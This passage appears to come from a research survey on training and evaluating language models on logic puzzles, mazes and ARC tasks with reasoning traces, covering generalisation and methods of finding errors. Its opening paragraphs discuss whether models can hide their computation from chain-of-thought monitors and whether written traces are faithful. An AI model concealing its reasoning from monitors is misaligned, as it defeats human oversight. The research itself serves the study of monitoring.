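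Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it solved systems of equations with written steps, and found that each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal activity just before the model wrote it down. In that case, the text did correspond to something the model was computing. But they also showed that a model can do useful computation while writing only a row of dots, which supports the warning that its text may leave things out.

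Other researchers defend traces as a way to monitor models. Scott Emmons and others found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task can't be done without written steps. Puduppully and colleagues, who cite this work, respond that a necessary trace can still be wrong, since many correct answers in their own study had invalid traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues advise checking the solution rather than relying on the trace. That is sound advice for a maze, where a program can follow the path and check whether it reaches the goal. It is less useful to someone who already knows the answer is wrong and wants to find the mistake that caused it.

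## Does the gain carry over to new and harder puzzles?

A model can improve on its training puzzles, and on others from the same source, without learning a rule that works anywhere else. Researchers test for this by changing the puzzles and measuring how much of the gain remains. In most of the experiments below, accuracy fell sharply when the puzzles differed much from those in training. Only some of these experiments involved training models to write traces, and the others provide a baseline for judging that training.

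### A ladder of tests

The tests form a ladder, from puzzles that differ from the training set only in detail to tasks that aren't puzzles at all. For a model trained on three-house puzzles, the ladder could look like this:

| Test | Example | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh puzzles from a trained family | New names, same kinds of clue | The model did more than memorise its training puzzles | It learned little beyond those puzzles |
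| Same rule, another size | Five houses | Its method doesn't depend on the size | Its method is tied to the size, or it slips more often on big puzzles |
| Longer solutions | Clues that take 20 deductions to combine | It can keep a procedure going | Its procedure is unreliable, or small errors have built up |
| Unseen families | A new clue type, such as "two houses stand between Ana and Ben" | It can extend or recombine what it learned | It lacks the new rule, or can't combine the old ones |
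| Other benchmarks | Logic-grid puzzles by other authors | It doesn't rely on one generator's habits | The new puzzles are harder as well as different |
| Other kinds of task | School arithmetic | It learned something general, such as checking its work | Very little about whether it learned the puzzle's rule |

A model that has only fitted the training distribution can pass the test with fresh puzzles, because they have the same statistical patterns as the training set. Changing the size or length is more revealing, because the rule from training still gives the right answer and a solver that had fully learned it should pass. Towards the bottom of the table, a pass is impressive but a failure is hard to interpret, since a person could master logic grids and still be bad at fractions.

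### Fresh puzzles and altered ones

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured memorisation by altering Knights and Knaves puzzles that a model had trained on. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "Ana and I are both knights." Ben must be lying, because otherwise Ana would be a knight who had falsely called him a knave. So Ben is a knave and Ana is a knight. If Ben instead says, "Exactly one of us is a knight," then Ben is the knight and Ana is the knave. The two versions are about equally hard, so a model that can work out the first should also be able to work out the second.

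The memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not in the altered one. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.5.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini and found scores of around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight characters. Changing what a character said hurt performance more than rewording the puzzle did. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy dropped almost to zero.

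The models also learned something more general, as they got better at fresh puzzles during training. Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles in total as training went on, but when the training puzzles it had solved were changed, it failed a smaller share of them. Its accuracy on fresh puzzles improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, and memorising those answers could not explain this improvement.

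Fine-tuning on ARC-TGI puzzles improved two models and made a third worse. Lehmann and colleagues drew 100 puzzles from each of 200 task families, and used half for training and half for testing. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 8% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6% to 17%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 9% to 6%. The researchers suggest that differences in architecture were responsible. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, may also have suited Qwen3-8B badly. It was the same for all three models, and Nishat and colleagues got their best results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with a rate ten times as high.

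In Nishat and colleagues' study, Qwen3-1.7B reached 54.4% accuracy on new puzzles from families it had trained on. Accuracy was high in roughly 50 of 191 families and almost zero in many others. On the same 50 test families, accuracy rose from 39.3% with 60 training families to 51.6% with 193, although the larger training set also contained more than three times as many puzzles.

Neither team describes traces as training targets, so these scores show how far a model can get without learning to write them.

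### The same rule at another size

Nishat and colleagues also trained models on one size of grid and tested them on another. They used 50 training puzzles from each of 123 families. Small grids measured at most 15 by 15 cells, and large ones more than 16 by 16.

| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
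|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B solved 65.0% of the large-grid puzzles after training on large grids, but only 24.3% after training on small ones. Large grids have more cells to get right, so some decline would be expected even from a model that knew the rule. Still, the large puzzles were within Qwen3-1.7B's ability, and what it had learned from small grids mostly didn't work on them.

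The model may still have learned a rule. A model reads a grid as a string of tokens, row by row, so a cell comes about 10 places after the cell above it in a grid 10 columns wide, and about 20 places after it in a grid 20 columns wide. A model might learn to move an object down one row by copying it 10 places along, which is a real procedure that fails on wider grids. Traces could help if they made the model work out rows and columns explicitly, but the ARC-TGI traces only state the rule.

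Results were more encouraging on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Xie and colleagues trained each model on puzzles with a fixed number of characters, then tested it on puzzles with different numbers, from two to eight. Accuracy improved for most combinations, including those where the test puzzles had more characters than the training puzzles, although the gains were larger on puzzles with six or fewer characters.

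This transfer did not require traces. GPT-4o-mini trained on the answers to 10,000 eight-character puzzles solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none, and about 90% of puzzles with four or five characters. The researchers found similar evidence in Llama3-8B's internal activity. After answer-only training, a simple classifier could use the activity at the best layer to tell almost perfectly whether a statement about a puzzle was true. It did much worse with activity from the model before training.

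Xie and colleagues also trained models on the same kinds of puzzle using traces that a program wrote in ordinary language. Few others have compared training on such traces with training on answers alone. With 10,000 puzzles, GPT-4o-mini generally did better with traces than with answers alone. Llama3-8B struggled to learn from traces, at least with 1,000 puzzles or fewer. Training on traces did not consistently reduce how much GPT-4o-mini memorised.

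The GPT-4o-mini model trained on eight-character traces sometimes got stuck on two-character puzzles, which should have been the easiest. It kept repeating the routine it had learned from long puzzles, listing assumptions and contradictions without reaching a conclusion.

### Longer solutions

In the maze study, the training targets did include traces. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* search records were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then tested it on mazes that needed shorter or longer searches. All the mazes came from the same generator and had the same grid size.

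| Length of the reference trace | Mazes solved | Correct paths that came with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of A* but not its mechanism. The algorithm works the same way however long the search takes.

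Longer traces give the model more chances to make a mistake, but this explains only part of the drop. If traces in the training range average 2,250 tokens and the risk of a fatal mistake is the same at every token, a model that solves 67.8% of the mazes in that range would solve about 48% of the mazes in the longest group, three times the actual figure.

Another possible cause is that the model was trained from scratch and had never processed text as long as the harder mazes required, so it had no practice handling tokens that far from the start. It may have failed to generalise to those positions even if it had learned how to search. A pretrained model would be a better test of the researchers' conclusion, because it has usually been trained on much longer documents.

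The decline in trace validity is harder to dismiss because it was measured only on mazes that the model solved. In the longest group, almost half of the correct paths followed a search that broke the rules of A*.

### New combinations of familiar steps

How a puzzle family differs from the training families matters more than whether it is new. A model that Valmeekam and colleagues trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes solved 83.2% of mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm, a type it had never seen, compared with 79.9% of new Wilson mazes. Wilson's and Kruskal's algorithms both produce mazes without loops. The model solved none of the Drunkard mazes, which are open and cave-like.

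Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled the difference more precisely in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace shows the string after the first.

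Zhao and colleagues' models got 100% of the traces and answers entirely right when the test used the same pair of operations as the training. When they trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, moving a letter twice, only 0.01% of the responses were right.

On the pair of operations left out of training, the models got the intermediate step right every time but the answer almost always wrong. Given APPLE, a model would correctly write PPLEA and then fail to move the next letter. Zhao and colleagues think the models followed the most similar pair from training, in which the second operation was a replacement.

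Conversely, models trained only on replacing and then moving always got the right answer when asked to move and then replace, but their intermediate step was always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, which is CCYRN either way, so a model could apply the operations in the order it was trained on and still get the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. With two operations and three training pairs, a model can fit the training data perfectly by memorising what to do for each pair, so training does little to make it learn the operations separately. Adding examples of a new pair, at about 0.015% of the training data, was generally enough for a model to adapt quickly. This could mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed, or only that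 the pair was no longer new.

They also offer a mathematical argument, which limits how large the error on a test can be:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here B is the largest possible loss on a problem, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the error must grow with Δ. When a model trained on three-house puzzles is tested on five-house puzzles, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, for any model, even one that solves every puzzle.

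In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested new combinations with full puzzles in ordinary language. Each puzzle lists several people who live on different floors of a tower, identifies their best friends, and gives clues about the floors, such as that Zoe lives three floors above Ella. A solver program generated traces that show how to deduce the answer step by step without guessing. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on general text, then on about 796,000 of these traces for puzzles with six to nine people.

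The training clues used phrases such as "Ava's best friend" or "the person on the second-highest floor", but never combined them, as in "the best friend of the person on the highest floor". Solving a combined clue takes two familiar lookups, one after the other.

The model solved 86.97% of new puzzles with eight or nine people and only familiar phrases. It solved 1.86% of puzzles of the same size with the new combinations, and 0.03% of puzzles with both the new combinations and 10 or 11 people.

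This drop is as large as the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, but exact match exaggerates it. Every puzzle in the harder set needs two to four steps with a new combination, and one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. If a typical puzzle has three such steps, and they are the only extra difficulty, the model gets each one right about 28% of the time. That is poor for a combination of two familiar lookups, but well above zero.

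### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the kind of imitation that trace training uses, on an arithmetic card game called GeneralPoints and a navigation task with images. When the rules changed, for example in the values of the picture cards, models trained by reinforcement learning kept their gains, while models trained by imitation appeared to have memorised the old rules. Reinforcement learning still needed some imitation first so that the model would answer in a stable format.

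Song and colleagues' experiment shows how trace training can work together with training on the model's own correct attempts. After the trace training, they gave the model new puzzles, including ones with the unfamiliar combinations, and had it make 16 attempts at each. They then trained it on the correct attempts, giving more weight to those from puzzles it rarely solved. The model learned nothing from puzzles it failed on every attempt.

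| Test puzzles, all with new combinations | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 people | 1.86% | 24.54% |
| 10 or 11 people | 0.03% | 16.91% |
| 12 people | 0.00% | 5.58% |

The two larger sizes come from a separate, longer run that included puzzles with 10 or 11 people. By the end, the combinations were no longer new to the model, so the first two results show that it could learn them through practice. The 12-person result is the real test of generalisation, because training never included puzzles of that size.

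The traces gave the model enough early successes to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, it solved about 13% of eight- and nine-person puzzles with new combinations at least once in 16 attempts. A model trained only on general text never solved one, so it would have had no correct answers to reinforce. Song and colleagues varied the amount and timing of trace training but didn't compare traces with answers alone, so it's unclear whether training on answers would have provided the same start.

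Training longer on the traces didn't reliably prepare a model better for reinforcement learning. At the higher of two learning rates, four passes through the traces gave a higher score on familiar puzzles than two passes (90.70% compared with 86.97%). But after reinforcement learning, the four-pass model solved only 15.15% of the eight- and nine-person puzzles with new combinations, while the two-pass model solved 24.54%. At the lower rate, four passes worked better than two. A model's score straight after trace training is therefore a poor guide to how much it can learn later. The best results came from mixing traces into the general text and keeping some during reinforcement learning.

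Other results complicate the claim that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. Xie and colleagues found that imitation produced both memorisation and transfer to other puzzle sizes, even when models were trained on answers alone. In experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved abilities that a model already had in part, but did not create one it lacked. When they applied it to their model trained on correct Wilson traces, using more Wilson mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% on Wilson mazes and from 54.0% to 62.4% on the corridor-filled DFS mazes, but ended at zero on Drunkard mazes. A model trained on random-wall mazes, which could already solve 62.1% of Drunkard mazes, improved to 91.2% on them after reinforcement learning.

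### Other benchmarks

Lehmann and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which people designed one by one. Phi-4 solved about 8% and Llama-3.1-8B about 5%, compared with 16% and 17% on fresh ARC-TGI puzzles. Versions trained on the official ARC-AGI-1 training tasks solved about 3% of the evaluation tasks. Their lower score could be due to the amount of training data, since the official set has 400 puzzles and the ARC-TGI set had 10,000. The researchers don't report how the models did on the evaluation tasks before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on ARC-TGI carried over, if any.

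In Nishat and colleagues' study, the drop was much steeper. Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.4% on trained families but at most 3.5% on ARC-AGI, and the other two models reached at most 2.75% and 2.0%. These ARC-AGI figures overstate typical performance because they are each model's best result from several tests during training. Qwen3-1.7B's score fluctuated between 0.25% and 3.5%, even as it improved on the trained families.

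Most ARC tasks have their own rules, so a model could learn every trained rule perfectly and still fail them. Nishat and colleagues point out that the official tasks are also harder, so the drop has two causes. They designed their setup to allow a cleaner test, on puzzles generated from families the model had not trained on, but did not report results for it. That test would be especially useful for studying traces, because if learning to write out a rule helps a model find new rules, a model trained on traces should beat these baselines on unseen families.

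### Other kinds of task

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *FINEREASON* that training models on puzzles also improved their school mathematics. They used two small tasks that start from a partly completed puzzle. In one, the model judges whether the puzzle can still be solved. In the other, it makes the next move or, if the puzzle can no longer be solved, takes back the last one. The training puzzles were Sudokus, graph colouring and the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

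Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of a reasoning model from DeepSeek, without reference traces to imitate. They used 2,000 training examples, either all mathematics or half mathematics and half puzzles. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 65.5% | 45.6% |
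| | Mathematics only | 73.6% | 51.1% |
| | Mathematics and puzzles | 76.1% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| | Mathematics only | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| | Mathematics and puzzles | 87.4% | 71.4% |

The comparison is demanding because the puzzles replaced half of the mathematics examples. For the larger model, they raised the GSM8K score from 82.3% to 87.4% but the MATH score by only 0.7 points. In a later experiment with 10,000 examples and the smaller model, the best mix was 80% mathematics and 20% puzzles.

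Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check their position and correct mistakes, which is useful in mathematics too. Another explanation is that they learned to be brief. The researchers limited every response to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing, and these models tend to write long traces. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, so practice on short puzzle tasks could raise its mathematics score just by teaching it to finish within the limit. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

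The PuzzleWorld experiment described earlier is the closest test of whether gains from training on reference traces carry over. Training on puzzlehunt solutions barely changed the total score on four types of visual question.

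## How can a trace show where a model goes wrong?

A wrong answer to the three-house puzzle could come from a misread clue, a bad inference or a name miscopied at the end. Exact-match scoring gives zero in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers compare the model's steps with a reference trace, check them against the rules, sort the mistakes into types, or work out which steps depend on which. They can also give the model part of a trace and see whether it then solves the puzzle.

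### Matching steps with a reference trace

In PuzzleWorld, a model's stepwise accuracy depends on the last reference step it completed. To find that step, Li and colleagues ask GPT-4o about each reference step separately. They also tried having GPT-4o read the whole solution and name the last completed step, but it sometimes named a step beyond the end of the trace.

The three-house trace has four steps, and a model's score depends only on the last step it meets. A model that gets as far as step 2 and then puts Cy in the wrong house scores 2/4, while one that guesses "Ana is in house 2 and Ben is in house 3" scores 4/4. Li and colleagues accept this because human solvers skip steps too. For example, someone with three letters of a four-letter answer can often guess the fourth. Lucky guesses are unlikely when the answer is a phrase like ROLL WITH IT, and when Li and colleagues read the models'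 solutions, they found no right answer that lacked the necessary reasoning.

The score can also be too low. Suppose a solver takes the other valid route, starting with Cy, and gets stuck after narrowing Cy down to house 1 or 2. It scores 0/4 because that step isn't in the reference trace. A solver who follows the reference trace and gets stuck after step 2 has also narrowed Cy down to two houses, but scores 2/4. A solver who finishes by the other route still gets full marks because the last line matches, so the problem mainly affects failed attempts, which are the ones that need diagnosing.

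In the comparison on 20 puzzles, GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by 8.3 points on average and had a correlation of 0.829 with them. To test whether the judge credits other routes to the answer, Li and colleagues had GPT-5-mini paraphrase the solutions to a tenth of the puzzles. The new scores had a correlation of 0.885 with the old ones and differed by 6.6 points on average. The researchers conclude that the judge can credit alternative solutions, but a paraphrase follows the same route in different words, so the test gives little evidence about how the judge scores solvers who take a different route.

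Li and colleagues looked most closely at OpenAI's o3, which solved 14% of the puzzles and had an average stepwise accuracy of 40%. Its most common stepwise score was 0, which they attribute to a habit of committing to its first idea. In one puzzle, the solver has to read musical notes as binary in the first line, Morse code in the second and flag semaphore in the third. o3 noticed the Morse code, applied it to every line and carried on even though the result was nonsense. A score of 0 means that o3 matched none of the reference steps, but it could still have considered other ideas, so the score alone doesn't establish this habit.

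The average also does not show the effect of difficulty. o3 solved 18.5% of the easy puzzles and 9.6% of the hard ones, but its stepwise accuracy was about 40% on both, so it must have earned more partial credit on the hard puzzles.

The researchers went through 30 of o3's failures by hand and labelled the kind of step that stopped it in each. Sixteen of these steps (53%) involved spatial reasoning or sketching. In one puzzle, o3 solved the word clues but lost the layout of four interlocking loops when it tried to write them out as text. With only 30 failures, the true share could plausibly be from about 35% to 70%. Even 35% would be well above the 12.3% of reference steps that produce a figure, although that percentage may undercount spatial steps, since some may not need a figure.

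### Checking steps against the rules

A program that encodes the rules can check a move without a reference trace, so the solver can take any route. The board checker in Pencil Puzzle Bench, by Waugh, reports which rule was broken and highlights the offending cells, such as two equal digits in a Sudoku row. It first tests local rules, such as the one against repeated digits. Rules about the whole board, such as "all cells must be filled", are less useful for diagnosis because every unfinished board breaks them.

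Models can use these error messages too. Waugh let them make moves, check the board and start again without limit. Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, solved none of 30 puzzles when it had to give the whole solution at once, but 30% of them with the checker. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting improved from 20.2% to 56.0% on 84 puzzles. The error messages may account for only part of these gains, because the models also had many more turns, with a median of 29 per attempt.

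A rule check can still miss a move that makes the puzzle unsolvable, such as "Ana is in house 1". In FineReason, Chen and colleagues test whether models detect this kind of mistake. They use the same two tasks as in their training experiment: judging whether a position can still be solved, and making the next move. A program searches every position a solver could reach and labels each one solvable if at least one solution remains.

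In the second task, the researchers tell the model whether the position is solvable, so a wrong move can't result from misjudging its solvability. The table shows the share of correct answers for three models from 2024.

| Model | Sudoku: solvable? | Sudoku: next move | Logic grids: solvable? | Logic grids: next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 38.8% | 52.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 69.2% | 48.8% | 89.0% | 51.4% |
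| o1 | 81.0% | 70.2% | 88.8% | 77.6% |

On logic grids, o1 and Gemini judged positions equally well, but Gemini was much worse at choosing the next move. Their scores on whole puzzles, 45.7% and 34.8%, could not show the source of the gap. GPT-4o had a more basic problem with Sudoku, recognising only 6.4% of the dead ends and assuming that almost every position was solvable.

Two features of the test make the results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues compare scores on the first task with the 50% expected from random guessing, but 406 of the 500 logic-grid positions were dead ends. A model that always answered "no" would have scored 81.2%, so 89% is less impressive than it looks. The most common mistake at Sudoku dead ends was failing to go back exactly one step. Some models went back further, and others went back and immediately tried something else. Either could be a sensible way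 to solve a Sudoku, so the test partly measures whether a model follows the instruction to make a single move.

The same search could find the first move in a model's own attempt that makes the puzzle unsolvable. When a puzzle has only one solution, this amounts to comparing each move with that solution, so the search would not flag a correct move that the model guessed.

Both kinds of check need rules that a program can apply. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the clues of their logic grids into code, and people then verified the code. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for puzzlehunts, because the steps are too varied and creative to write as explicit rules.

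### Sorting mistakes by type

People can classify mistakes even when no program can check the steps. Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, developed a set of categories by reading 150 model-written traces for logic-grid puzzles. They started with 30 traces and added more until no new kinds of mistake appeared. They split each trace into sentences and judged the premise and the conclusion of each sentence separately. Three sentences about the three-house puzzle illustrate the main distinctions:

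| Sentence | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Ben lives just to the left of Ana, so Ben is in house 1 or 2." | The premise is wrong because the model misread the clue. The inference is sound. |
| "Cy is not in house 3, so Cy is in house 2." | The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. |
| "Cy is in house 2, so Ana and Ben are in houses 1 and 3." | The model inherited the mistake from the sentence before. |

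The right repair depends on the kind of error. Presenting clues in a clearer form may help a model that misreads them, but it won't help one that draws bad inferences from correct premises. Correcting an inherited mistake is pointless if its source remains.

Tyagi and colleagues then had GPT-4o label 1,370 traces from five models. On a sample of 20 traces, its labels matched people's on 86% of the steps. This figure probably overstates how well GPT-4o identifies mistakes, because most steps contained none and were presumably the easiest to label. The most common mistakes were bad inferences from correct premises, including failures to rule out every option that a clue excludes. Most mistakes came in the second half of a trace.

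The best of the five models, GPT-4 Turbo, solved 5.11% of the 274 puzzles. Less than a year later, o1 solved 45.7% of the logic grids that Chen and colleagues took from the same collection. The error categories are still usable, but current models may not make the same mistakes in the same proportions. When the researchers added warnings based on these categories to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, it did no better, solving 10 of 60 small puzzles compared with 12 before.

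A wrong ARC answer can reveal the type of mistake even without a trace. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a method that searches for a short program that produces the wrong answer and compares it with a program for the correct rule. A language model then assigns the difference to one of seven categories. In one task, the solver has to arrange four copies of a grid in a square, turning each copy 90 degrees further than the last. One wrong answer left out the rotations, another used reflections instead, and a third applied the right rule to only part of the grid. The program reproduces the solver's answer, but the solver may have reached it another way.

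### Finding the first wrong step

One early mistake can cause many later ones, so the first is usually the most useful to find. Language models used to be poor at this. Gladys Tyen and others summed up their 2023 results in the title *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!* Tyagi and colleagues cite the Tyen group's experiment with GPT-4 as evidence that judging reasoning was still a challenge.

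A mistake in a trace can be hard to locate because it may look harmless until later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a checker reading a trace in order may reject a step that only exposes an earlier mistake. For example, if a solver wrongly begins with "Ana is in house 1", a checker could easily blame the later line that puts Cy in house 3, even though that line follows correctly from the ones before it.

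Newer prompts try to prevent this. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) numbers a model's steps and asks the model for the number of the first step with a critical error, or 0 if there is none. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that reveals that the final answer is wrong and asks where the reasoning first went wrong, not where the failure became visible. The prompt tells the model to stop at the first step it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps. "Ana is in house 1" fails this test. Revealing that the answer is wrong makes the task easier, but anyone diagnosing a failure already has that information.

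Another approach looks for steps where the model was unsure. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) tests whether the first wrong sentence is among the 10% or 20% that a method flags as most uncertain. This test requires labels showing where the first mistake occurs. For 180 responses to mathematics and general reasoning questions, human checks agreed with the study's labels 93.9% of the time. This approach can't catch every mistake, since a model may misread a clue with complete confidence.

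Recent models do much better than GPT-4 did. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was given problems without the right answers, and it marked mistakes in other models' traces and suggested corrections. A second OpenAI model checked 48 of the marked steps. It confirmed errors in 42 and accepted the corrections for 33 of those. The check did not cover any mistakes that GPT-6 Astra missed, and the second model may misjudge some steps in the same way. It also did not confirm that each marked step was the first mistake in its trace.

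### Mapping which steps depend on which

To find where a mistake began, a researcher needs to know which earlier steps each step relies on. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) turns traces into graphs that record this. For the three-house puzzle, the graph would link step 1 to step 2, and both step 2 and the second clue to step 3. If the model put Cy in the wrong house at step 3, the graph would show that step 4 followed from that mistake.

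The researchers build each graph in three stages:

1. Pattern-matching software and GPT-5.2 extract the individual claims from the trace, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is a tent".
2. GPT-5-mini looks for the earlier claims from which each claim follows and links them.
3. A program checks claims about the solution against the correct solution, and claims about the rules against the clues. If the trace makes an assumption in order to refute it, the program doesn't count the assumption as a mistake.

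The program skips claims that depend on the current state of the board, such as "column 5 already has two tents". These made up less than 15% of claims on average.

Berdoz and colleagues then measure how many of the claims are true, how many support the solution, and how deep in the graph the first wrong claim appears. A claim's depth is the length of the longest chain of links leading to it. They also define a measure of efficiency, η:

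η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

V is the number of claims in the graph, and C is the smallest number of claims needed to state the solution. H is the entropy of a flow through the graph, which measures how widely the flow spreads. The flow starts in equal amounts at the claims that depend on no others and follows the links, dividing equally wherever they branch. The efficiency is 0 when the flow spreads evenly over all the claims, so that H equals log V, and 1 when it spreads evenly over only C claims. For example, in a graph of 48 claims for a puzzle whose solution takes three, an even flow through 12 claims gives an efficiency of log 4 / log 16, or 0.5.

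The researchers tested this on Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees so that no two tents touch. In 85 traces that led to correct solutions, efficiency was almost uncorrelated with length (−0.05). Longer traces mostly contained more checking. The researchers also compared 10 failed traces with 35 correct ones for puzzles of the same sizes.

| Average | Correct traces | Failed traces |
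|---|---|---|
| Claims that were true | 90% | 78% |
| Depth of first wrong claim (normalised) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Number of claims | 168 | 256 |
| Claims that supported the solution | 43% | 33% |
| Efficiency | 0.127 | 0.055 |

Berdoz and colleagues conclude that failing models reason less directly from early on, rather than making a single late mistake. Their evidence is ten failures on one kind of puzzle, which is too little to be sure. About a tenth of the claims in the correct traces were also wrong. A model can make a mistake and recover, so the first wrong claim in a failed trace isn't necessarily the one that caused the failure.

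The links are also less reliable than the claims. The researchers checked 200 of the inferences that GPT-5-mini had identified and found 75.5% fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. If errors in the links are independent, then when someone traces a mistake back through three inferences, there is about a 43% chance that all three are fully correct. A missing premise could be the claim that introduced the mistake.

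### Supplying part of the trace

The methods so far rely on what a model has written, so they are of little use when a model answers with only a grid. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) also notes that collections like ARC usually don't include the rules of their puzzles, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the intended rule. ARC-TGI does include the rules, in traces that have an input chain about the input grids and a transformation chain about the rule.

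By supplying one part and withholding the other, researchers could test where a model gets stuck. Take the ARC-TGI family in which the solver gathers coloured segments into a stack. A model that fails when it sees only the grids could try again with each part of the trace:

| What the model receives | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Grids and input chain ("The grid contains several separate horizontal segments") | It had trouble recognising the segments |
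| Grids and transformation chain ("Gather the segments at the bottom and line up their right ends") | It had trouble finding the rule |
| Grids and both chains | It had trouble with both |

A model that still fails when given both chains probably can't carry out the rule, because the chains already describe the objects and what to do with them.

Using traces to find where a model goes wrong is still a proposal. Lehmann and colleagues showed models only the grids when they tested them on ARC-TGI. Nishat and colleagues put the description and the trace into the prompt together, so their results can't show the effect of each one separately.

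Similar tests exist for image puzzles. *PuzzleVQA* (2024) gave models correct explanations of parts of a puzzle, and found that GPT-4V's main weaknesses were seeing what was in the image and working out the pattern. Other models needed more of the explanation. *The Jumping Reasoning Curve?* (2025) repeated the analysis on newer OpenAI models, using prompts that supplied the visual details or explained the pattern. *VRIQ* (2026) ran a similar test on newly written puzzles, to reduce the risk that models had seen them in training.

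*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the ARC-TGI proposal. The researchers had a model describe each image in a puzzle separately, then gave the descriptions and the images to a model to solve the puzzle. Because the describing model saw only one image at a time, its descriptions couldn't reveal the rule that connected them. On three sets of ARC-style puzzles, models did significantly better with descriptions, even ones they had written themselves. A weaker model with a stronger model's descriptions did nearly as well as the stronger model working alone.

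Wang and colleagues also read the models' traces and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. They divided each solution into seeing the examples, finding the rule, seeing the test image and applying the rule, and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. This method favours perception as the explanation, because if a model misread the examples and would also have missed the rule, it counts only the perception failure. The improvement from descriptions is better evidence, because it shows what happens when perception becomes easier.

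With ARC-TGI, the two kinds of difficulty would be harder to separate. Whoever wrote the input chain already knew the rule, so a sentence that mentions horizontal segments also hints that they matter. The transformation chain mentions them too, which helps a model that hadn't recognised them. A model given both chains could also fail for reasons other than poor execution. *ARCANA* (2026) warns that rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and expresses them as code instead. Longer prompts may also confuse small models, so a fair test would need a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length.

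The test would still be worth running because existing diagnoses of ARC failures disagree. *Slots, Transitions, Loops* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could identify the general idea of a task but had trouble carrying out the spatial changes. If that is the main problem, the transformation chain should help little. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points to an earlier stage. It examines an agent playing the games of ARC-AGI-3. Of the 40.6 points the agent missed, 29.3 were on levels it never cleared. On the levels where it stalled, it restated its goal a median of eight times, compared with once on levels it cleared. The study attributes these failures to "perceptual misinduction", which covers both misreading the screen and inferring the wrong rule. Giving the agent an accurate description of the screen, with no hint about the rule, would help to show which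 of the two was responsible.

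## Does a model's own trace show how it reached its answer?

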